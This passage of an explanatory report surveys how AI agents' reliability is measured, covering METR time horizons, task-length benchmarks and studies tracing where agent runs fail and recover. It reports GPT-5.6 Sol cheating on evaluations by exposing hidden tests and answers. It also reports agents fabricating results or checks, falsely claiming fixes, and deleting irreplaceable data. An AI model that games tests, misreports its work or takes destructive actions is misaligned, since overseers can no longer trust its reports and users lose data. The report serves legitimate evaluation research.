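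The researchers can rerun their procedure on newer sessions, which leaves less time for tasks to leak into training data. A later batch of 11,638 sessions yielded 34 more tasks.

The tasks in both benchmarks are short. Lv and colleagues stopped each run after ten minutes, and about 95% of successful runs finished within five. In ShellBench, the median run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness.

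## How success falls with task length in METR's measurements

ShellBench's runs are too short to show how an agent performs as its work gets longer. METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure this. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours describe the difficulty of the task, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

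### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, the agent has to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours. All the tasks are scored automatically.

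METR first measures how long tasks take people. Its contractors are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they get roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

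The agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times in METR's current procedure. Each run counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h/4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

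The human times come from people who are new to the task, so these times are longer than an insider would need. On some problems from METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. No model solved it in 30 runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes new measurements, therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

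Another bias probably has the opposite effect and makes the estimates of human time too low, because averaging only the successful attempts leaves out the people who would have needed longest. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR encouraged people to give up on tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people is far too small and biased to support the conclusions drawn from it. This is a fair objection to any single model's horizon, but a weaker one to the trend, because an error in a task's length shifts all models' horizons in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues give this as their reason for trusting the slope more than any individual model's value.

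### Running out of long tasks

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

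To find the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to one half, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, but it has few long ones. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. Running those five more often wouldn't help much, because the result would still depend on whether two or three of them happened to suit the agent.

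METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite in January 2026, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

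An hour of human time doesn't always mean the same difficulty for an AI, and adding longer tasks won't fix this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed as expected. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in the chart's middle years may reflect this flat stretch.

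### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are much tidier than most work. To see how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues checked the longer tasks for 16 features that they expected to make real work harder. These included a novel situation, a limited resource that the agent had to use wisely, the possibility of an irreversible mistake, and the need to coordinate with something in real time. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

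Each additional messiness feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length alone would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. But models improved just as fast on the messier tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

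This is decent evidence that some messiness lowers a model's success by a fixed amount without slowing its progress. But the tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues think that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending their straight line to such a task would lower success by 47 to 96 percentage points, which mostly shows that the line can't be extended that far. They also chose features that they thought current models struggled with, so the estimated drop of 8 percentage points per point of messiness may be too high for later models.

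METR's November update includes tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a narrow set of research tasks, but they are consistent with an earlier finding on METR's tracker that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

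### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol concealed code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

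The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

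Counting the cheating runs as failures seems right for measuring reliability, because someone who asks for a working program and gets one built around a stolen answer key doesn't have what they asked for. It is less convincing for measuring capability, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. The 11.3-hour figure could therefore understate GPT-5.6 Sol's capability, though it gives a reasonable idea of how the model actually performs.

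Even then, the figure belongs partly to the test. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. A company that words its instructions differently could see much more or much less of it. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

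In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model of how success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. This is the per-step model with minutes in place of steps. If the agent completes half of all tasks of length h, it completes a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. Its success rate on a task of length t is

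S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

so h works like a half-life. To find the 80% horizon, set S(t) to 0.8 and solve for t, which gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. The 90% horizon is 0.15h and the 99% horizon is about 0.014h.

The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test, because every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 of its 50% horizon.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | 0.32 of the 50% horizon | 0.32 |
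| Models in Kwa and colleagues | 2 seconds to 110 minutes | four to six times shorter | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

The horizons in the table have wide margins of error, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's first estimates, from December 2025. Still, all the ratios are well below 0.32, so agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from their 50% horizon.

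One explanation is that the tasks are a mixture. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 30 hours on the other half. With t in hours, its overall success rate is

S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t) + ½ × 2^(−t/30)

At 0.7 hours, the agent completes about 62% of the tasks in the weaker half and 98% of those in the stronger half, which averages 80%. At 3.6 hours, it completes about 8% and 92%, which averages 50%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.19, even though the agent fails at a constant rate within each task. It would complete a quarter of 30-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the stronger half. If it had a half-life of 3.6 hours on every task, it would complete 0.3%.

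The half-lives are invented, but METR's results for GPT-5 are direct evidence of a mixture. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. As with ShellBench, the average combines tasks the agent can nearly always do with tasks it can hardly ever do.

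Broken tasks could produce the same ratio. Suppose faulty tests make 10% of tasks impossible, and the agent fails at a constant rate on the rest. Its 80% horizon is then log₂(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.17 half-lives, and its 50% horizon is log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 half-lives. The ratio is 0.20, about the same as in the mixture. Nobody has shown that 10% of METR's tasks are broken, but the audits of SWE-bench make the figure plausible. If faulty tests are the explanation, the agent is more dependable than it looks, which matters to anyone deciding what to delegate.

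Fithian's flat stretch can also make 80% horizons imprecise. If 5-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard for a model, a small change in its success rate can move its 80% horizon from one length to the other. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies at the edge of that stretch, so its ratio of 0.09 may be especially imprecise.

These disagreements about the shape of the curve matter more at stricter success rates. If Claude Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate, its 50% horizon would imply a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons, would imply about 7 seconds. METR says it doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be very sensitive to broken tasks.

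### Making a task longer on purpose

METR compares tasks of different lengths, which usually also differ in other ways. Several other groups have instead lengthened a single kind of task. Sinha and colleagues, for example, had models keep running sums and found that planted errors made the models less accurate unless they reasoned at length first.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four artificial tasks. In the task most like agent work, the model had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each step to find the next link. Seven of the nine models always succeeded on chains of two links, but on chains of 16 links the best model succeeded 33% of the time.

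Mittal concludes that success falls geometrically, as p^N would predict, and reports that this shape fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The chain results don't fit it well. Qwen2.5-72B completed 13% of 16-link chains, so a constant error rate would give it about 36% of 8-link chains, but it completed 87%. DeepSeek-V3 completed every 4-link chain but only 27% of 16-link ones. For both models, success seems to stay high up to some length and then drop sharply.

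Mittal's projections for real work are also hard to accept. He gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. The projections may be averages over models and tasks with very different error rates, in which case they would be another mixture and wouldn't describe any one agent.

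In the other three tasks, Mittal kept the number of operations the same but gave the model a shortened history. Success then fell faster as tasks got longer. This is surprising because in the running sums, a history full of errors did harm. Perhaps trimming removes correct intermediate results along with the mistakes. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason to be careful about cutting an agent's history to save money.

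All nine models were small or old by 2026 standards, and the three commercial ones were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The chain task also had only about 15 trials at each length. The collapse at 16 links therefore shows little about current agents.

Microsoft's DELEGATE-52 used newer models and more realistic material. It tests what happens to a document when a model edits it repeatedly, in 52 professional fields from computer code to music notation. The researchers paired each edit with an instruction to undo it, so a perfect editor would end up with the original document. After 20 edits, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had damaged about a quarter of the content on average. Most of the damage came from occasional severe errors that the models did not report, so somebody who checked only the first few edits could easily have seen nothing wrong. Evenly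 spread, the same damage would have been a loss of only 1.4% per edit.

Of these experiments, DELEGATE-52 is the best evidence that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2024 and 2025. It is also unusual in giving the model no feedback on the damage it does. A coding agent would often get such feedback, because a similar error would stop the code from working.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened existing tasks in four fields with a benchmark called HORIZON. They added necessary intermediate steps, such as an extra permission check, to database and operating-system tasks. For web browsing and simulated robots, they joined several independent tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each attempted every set of tasks three times.

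Success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply in all four fields. The drop came after very small extensions in web browsing and robotics, but later in databases and operating systems. The researchers attribute this to differences between the fields. How the tasks were extended may also matter, since one extension adds a whole new task in web browsing but only a check or two in an operating system. If an agent succeeds on 80% of single tasks, it will complete three in a row only 51% of the time (0.8³), even if it is no worse at any of them. METR would not count such a chain as a longer task, because it defines a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

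HORIZON's curves also cover only two models, neither among the strongest of 2026. They are good evidence that extending a task slightly can push an agent past its limit, but weak evidence of where that limit is now.

### Length by field

*Beyond pass@1* is larger than any of these experiments, with 396 tasks, ten openly available models and 23,392 runs. It sorts tasks into four groups by how long they would take a person, rather than lengthening them. The groups have equal numbers of tasks from software engineering, web research and document processing. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded for six of the models and the average for all ten.

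| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

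GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on short tasks but fourth on the longest ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on short tasks but were 20 points apart on the longest.

*Beyond pass@1* concludes that success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. This is true of the early part of the curve for some weaker models, but the average doesn't fall between the third group and the fourth. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a steep fall followed by a flat stretch, and the results by field support that explanation. With partial credit for unfinished work, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

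Human time seems to be a poor guide to how much an agent has to do in these fields. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, because the person spends most of that time reading. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. DeepSeek V3 completed 80% of the tasks here that take a person more than two hours, but only 27% of 16-link chains in Mittal's study. The versions and harnesses may have differed, but the gap suggests that an agent's maximum length can mislead when given without the task.

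The same study tested a memory add-on that let models write notes to themselves and showed them those notes at every later turn. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, the notes did not improve any model's average score. The paper counts six models as worse off and four as unaffected, although some of these differ by no more than rounding. Four models scored clearly lower, by 0.06 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other six changed by 0.03 or less.

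Writing each note used up a step, and the notes took up more and more of the limited context. The result is good evidence against assuming that a simple notepad helps. It doesn't rule out better designs, such as notes the agent deletes after finishing a subtask. The study also left out commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and those models may use notes more effectively. Among the ten models it tested, the strongest lost 10 to 15 points between the shortest and longest tasks, so better models reduced the effect of length without removing it.

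### Which success rate matters

METR expects horizons at stricter success rates to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon. The main evidence is that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively in Kwa and colleagues' measurements. If the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon stays fixed, the 80% horizon reaches any given length a fixed number of doublings after the 50% horizon does. With a ratio of 0.2, the delay is 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at the more recent pace of one doubling every four months. With a ratio of 0.09, it is about 14 months.

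The delay for 99% is much less certain. It would be about two years under a constant failure rate, and nearly four on the curve that gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of seven seconds. Both figures assume that doubling continues and that the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons stays the same, and nobody has measured a 99% horizon. Agents have become better at changing course after a mistake, which is a reason to expect some improvement in reliability. But 50% and 80% are both far from 99%, so the fact that those two horizons have moved together is little evidence of how the 99% horizon will change.

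Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is already falling behind the trend. Using OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, he reports that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Such data is closer to what an employer wants to know than any benchmark, but it could mislead, because people tend to give agents harder work as they improve, which would keep the measured success rate down. METR's fixed tasks avoid that problem but are less like real work.

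For some work, the 50% horizon is the relevant one. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand and the result takes 20 minutes to check. An agent that succeeds half the time cuts a person's average time to 110 minutes, with 20 spent checking and an average of 90 spent redoing failures. This works only if the check catches every failure, as a good set of software tests might. Running the agent again won't always fix a failure, since GPT-5 never succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

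Without a dependable check, even the 80% horizon overstates how long a task an agent can be trusted with. An agent working at its 80% horizon would get the refund memo wrong more than twice a year, and the manager wouldn't know in which months. For now, though, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is probably better measured than its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about three hours, well within the range of METR's older suite, which has many more tasks of that length than of 16 hours.

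A company with one recurring job could test for 99% reliability itself, without waiting for METR. It could run the agent on data from past months, for which the right answers are already known, and count the failures. As with scope violations, it would take about 300 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. Few companies have 300 months of refund data, so most would have to create variations of the data they have, and the result would depend on how realistic those variations were.

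## How 95 failed runs missed the evidence of their own errors

METR's horizons measure how often agents fail at tasks of a given length, but not how a run goes wrong. In a study released in November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Villanova University traced 95 failed runs back to the point where each error began. In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence of the error appeared in the trajectory before the run ended. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent received the evidence but nobody acted on it.

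### The record of one failure

Wang and colleagues fill in the same record for every failure. They illustrate it with the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then waited 81 turns for a reply. (That run used Amazon's Nova Pro model and isn't one of the 95.)

| Part of the record | What happened in this run |
|---|---|
| Origin | The agent decided to edit the company's user directory instead of searching it |
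| Spread | It wrote "Hi Alex" to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and then believed it had asked Alex |
| Contradicting evidence | The directory listed two users called Alex Turner, and the message header showed the wrong recipient |
| Detection | None |
| Response | None |
| Consequence | 81 turns of waiting, no code copied, and an account that kept the wrong name |

A rule against editing the directory would have blocked the original decision. Comparing the greeting with the recipient's name would have caught the misdirected message, and a limit on identical waiting turns would have ended the run sooner. But returning the agent to an earlier state would not have undone the renaming of the account.

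### Where the errors began

In each of the 95 runs, several agents shared a task, usually answering a question by searching the web or reading files. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that handle browsing, files and code, produced 29 runs. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of specialists, produced 59. The other seven came from a mix of systems. Anthropic's model Claude read each run in full and filled in the record, following written instructions.

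Errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs. The final wrong answer, or the end of the run, came a median of 5.5 steps later. But many of these runs were short. The median CaptainAgent run in the sample had nine steps, so 18% of the way through was only the second step.

In 42% of the 95 runs, the failure began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision. In 26%, it began with a fabrication, where an agent asserted a fact or search result it had never obtained, or a check it had never carried out. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool returned a success message anyway. In another 11%, the failure began when an agent misread or dropped a result. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task, so the specialists never saw the real question.

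Agents acted on the contradicting evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs that contained it. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the evidence was already there when the error first appeared, so the agent could have avoided the error.

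### Replanning around a false belief

An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 failed runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, including some runs without a clear flag. No response removed the whole error, and only four removed part of it.

Magentic-One's orchestrator tracks progress, and it often detected when the agents were going round in circles and made a new plan. The new plan typically changed the agents' next step without correcting the false assumption behind the loop, so they ended up in another version of it. Suppose the agent writing the refund memo detects that its total is twice the finance department's, but still assumes that the orders table has one row per order. It might reload the files or rewrite the code, but it would count the same refunds several times on every attempt. To escape the loop, it has to question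 the note on the columns.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among coding agents. In 24% of failed runs, the agent detected that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps fixing the wrong problem. Those runs accounted for 39% of all the steps that agents took after their runs could no longer succeed.

The Villanova study's definitions almost guarantee its finding that no response fully removed an error, so the finding is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. If an agent had fully repaired an error, that error's consequences would not have reached the failure, and they would have recorded a different one. In most of the 11 runs they checked by hand, the agent had repaired a genuine error before another one made the run fail.

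### Blaming an agent or naming a type of failure

Earlier researchers explained failures in less detail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 systems, including the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs. For each run, people identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, the one that, if corrected, would have avoided the failure. The best automatic method in the paper identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

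The Villanova origin is the same step that humans chose as decisive in 40 of 88 runs. In another 37 it comes earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because the plan already contained a false assumption that the decisive step then acted on. The earlier point seems more useful for preventing a repeat, since an agent that corrects only the action may act on the same assumption again.

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) instead sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and missing or incorrect checks of the results (*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, 2026). The MAST collection covers 1,642 runs from seven frameworks (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026). A language model assigned the labels. Wang and colleagues point out that three people tested how well they agreed with one another on only 15 runs.

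Such labels take little effort to assign and are useful for counting, but one label can cover several causes. Wang and colleagues assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a garbled handoff, 4 with a misread result and 2 with faulty instructions. Checking the source of every claimed fact might have caught the fabrications, but it would not have revealed that a team was working on the wrong task. The labels also aren't specific to failed runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) cites MAST's finding that verification failures are frequent in successful runs too.

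In one run from the MAST collection, several agents worked on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. One of them ran a test script that opened an interactive window, which a person would have had to operate. The agent reported that the bug "has been resolved", but added at the end that its output was "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results, declared the fix tested and ended the task. MAST classifies this as disobeying a role and withholding information. Neither label captures that the planner treated a made-up output as a test result, which is the most useful detail for preventing a repeat.

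### Crashes that look like agents' mistakes

Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw Magentic-One runs stop after the model provider's content filter, which blocks text the provider considers unacceptable, rejected a request from the orchestrator. The harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

They searched the raw text of all 184 Who&When runs and found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the other 126 runs. In 25 of the 26, the harness supplied the final answer. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for 4 of those 25 failures and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, for the other 21.

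This is the study's most solid result, because anyone can repeat the text search and it requires no judgment about causes. It doesn't prove that all 21 labels are wrong. The blamed agents may have made real mistakes before the crash, and in their records, Wang and colleagues always trace the failure to a fault before the crash. But the crash ended any chance of recovery, so it seems fairer to count these runs as cut short than as failures by an agent, and to leave them out when testing how well a method assigns blame.

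The 16 runs that ended in crashes could also have inflated the study's main finding, because an agent can't act on evidence after its run has stopped. Even if all 16 contained unused evidence, leaving them out of the 95 would only lower the rate from 88% to 85%.

### How reliable the annotations are

No person independently read the runs to check Claude's records. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a human check would move some runs between categories such as "decision" and "fabrication". The 42% and 26% are therefore rough estimates.

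The best available check on the origins is to compare them with the decisive steps that humans chose, which Claude hadn't seen. Of the origins, 59% fall within one step of the human choice. The match was 66% on the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% on the longer Magentic-One runs. The CaptainAgent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random guesses in a nine-step run would fall within one step of each other 31% of the time.

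Other work suggests that early errors are the hardest to locate. *TrajAudit* (2026) tested an automatic diagnosis tool for coding agents. The tool found 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57% of those near the middle. Of its wrong guesses, 81% pointed to a step after the error. If Claude has the same tendency, the errors occurred even earlier than the Villanova study reports. But Claude was instructed to find the earliest fault, which may have led it to mark harmless early steps as errors.

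The sample also limits what the study can show about long tasks. Wang and colleagues ran out of budget after annotating 96 of 203 runs. One of the 96 had a correct answer, which left 95 failures. They had already excluded the seven longest runs, which were too long to read in one pass. In 92 of the 95 failures, no action affected a system outside the test, so the study contains almost no evidence about irreversible damage. The Who&When runs date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may use evidence better.

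### The runs that recovered

The most serious limitation is that the study looked only at failures. If an agent notices a contradiction, corrects itself and succeeds, its run never enters the sample. Suppose 1,000 runs contain evidence of an error. Agents act on it in 600, of which 50 fail anyway, and ignore it in 400, of which 360 fail. A study of only the 410 failures would find that agents ignored the evidence 88% of the time, when the rate across all 1,000 runs was 40%.

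Zhao and colleagues also studied successful runs. They collected 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, using seven models in three harnesses, and 610 of the runs succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, but two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels. The reviewers generally agreed, though seeing the same draft may have increased their agreement.

In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain a visible sign of an error (74% and 72%), but agents responded to such a sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. These response rates must cover only runs that had a sign, since only 74% of successful runs contained one. Across both groups, agents responded in about 56% of runs with a visible sign.

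The contrast between 92% and 37% is partly due to how Zhao and colleagues counted responses. In a failed run, a response counted only if it came while the run could still recover. The median run became unrecoverable at step 12, but the median first visible sign of an error came at step 16. Successful runs had no such deadline. The 56% is therefore probably too low, and agents ignore evidence much less often than a sample of failures suggests.

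In other respects, the coding runs support the Villanova findings. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, in failed runs with a median length of 27 steps. In 58% of failures, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, or acted on an unchecked assumption.

Sometimes, though, an agent has little evidence to notice. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23. Quickly checking which folder it was in would have exposed the mistake, but nothing prompted the agent to do so.

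Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that crashed or timed out, so their sample can't show how often crashes like Magentic-One's occur in coding work. The sample is also limited to models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

A sample of failed runs also leaves out runs that passed but caused harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal work and biological data analysis, and found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment, but the run still passed its test.

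### Using another model to find the mistake

Rahman and colleagues also had people mark the first mistake in each run. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs with a mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. The recovery rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in terminal work, which supplied about three times as many runs. Software agents usually overlooked their mistakes, but failing tests or error messages alerted them. Terminal agents more often noticed that something was wrong but lacked the feedback to fix it.

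Rahman and colleagues call these recovery results directional because they rest on smaller samples than their other findings. If the difference is real, good feedback matters more than whether an agent notices its own mistakes. Most of the Villanova runs involved research questions with no test that could fail, and the refund memo has no such test either.

A second model could supply some of the missing feedback. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents ignored could have caught 74% of the failures. But they based this estimate on the records and did not rerun any agents with a judge.

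Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that access to the evidence isn't enough to find an error. The researchers gave six leading models complete runs and asked them to find the first mistake. The best model found it in 26.8% of faulty software runs and 32.3% of faulty terminal runs. The models were better at detecting whether a run contained a mistake, but still not reliable. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty software runs, but its false alarms imply that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but caught only 32% of the faulty runs.

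Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a much smaller model, on the human labels and used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench (about seven more of 89 tasks) and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified (about twelve more of 500).

Scout's results are good evidence that a small trained checker can pick out better attempts. They are weaker evidence that locating mistakes makes agents more reliable, because Scout selected the attempt it rated most likely to be correct and did not repair any of them. The method also needs several complete attempts per task, about five on Terminal-Bench, which takes a lot of computation when a run lasts a day and is risky when a run changes a live system.

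Catching a mistake during a run is harder. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginnings of runs and asked whether each was already doomed. Even when told the task's requirements, it recognised only 28.8% of the doomed runs. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures while there was still time to recover, so most of its warnings would have come too late.

### Testing a cause by rerunning

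The Villanova origins, the decisive steps in Who&When and the MAST labels all come from reading finished runs. Nobody changed the supposed cause to see whether the run would then have succeeded. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* proposes a stricter standard, in which researchers restore the agent and its environment to a saved state, change only the supposed cause, and let the agent continue. For the refund memo, they could correct only the note on the columns. If the agent still double-counted the refunds, the note would not be the full explanation. Because results vary between runs, they would have to repeat the test several times with and without the correction.

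Some newer methods take a similar approach. DoVer, described in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), edits the suspected step of a failed run and reruns what follows. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, replays the start of a successful run and then inserts an error, so researchers know exactly where the run went wrong. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) plants faults in agents that search documents for answers, then lets the agents continue. Its results include the runs that recover, so it can measure how often agents overcome an error as well as how they fail.

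## Tests of recovery after an error or a broken tool

In 2026 several other groups tested how well agents recover, either by breaking a tool on purpose or by letting agents make their own mistakes.

### Which response repairs which damage

An agent, or the harness around it, has five main ways to respond to an error.

| Response | Damage it can repair | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the same action | A brief fault that changed nothing, such as a dropped connection | Does the action twice if the first attempt went through |
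| Replan | A wrong approach or a missing tool, while files and data are still sound | Leaves earlier damage in place |
| Restore a saved state | Corrupted files and false beliefs, if the harness saved a good copy of both | Can't reach anything outside the saved state |
| Compensate | An outside effect that has an opposite, such as a charge that a refund cancels | Nobody can unsend an email |
| Hand over to a person | Damage that the agent can't assess or may not fix | Takes somebody's time, and requires the agent to notice the problem |

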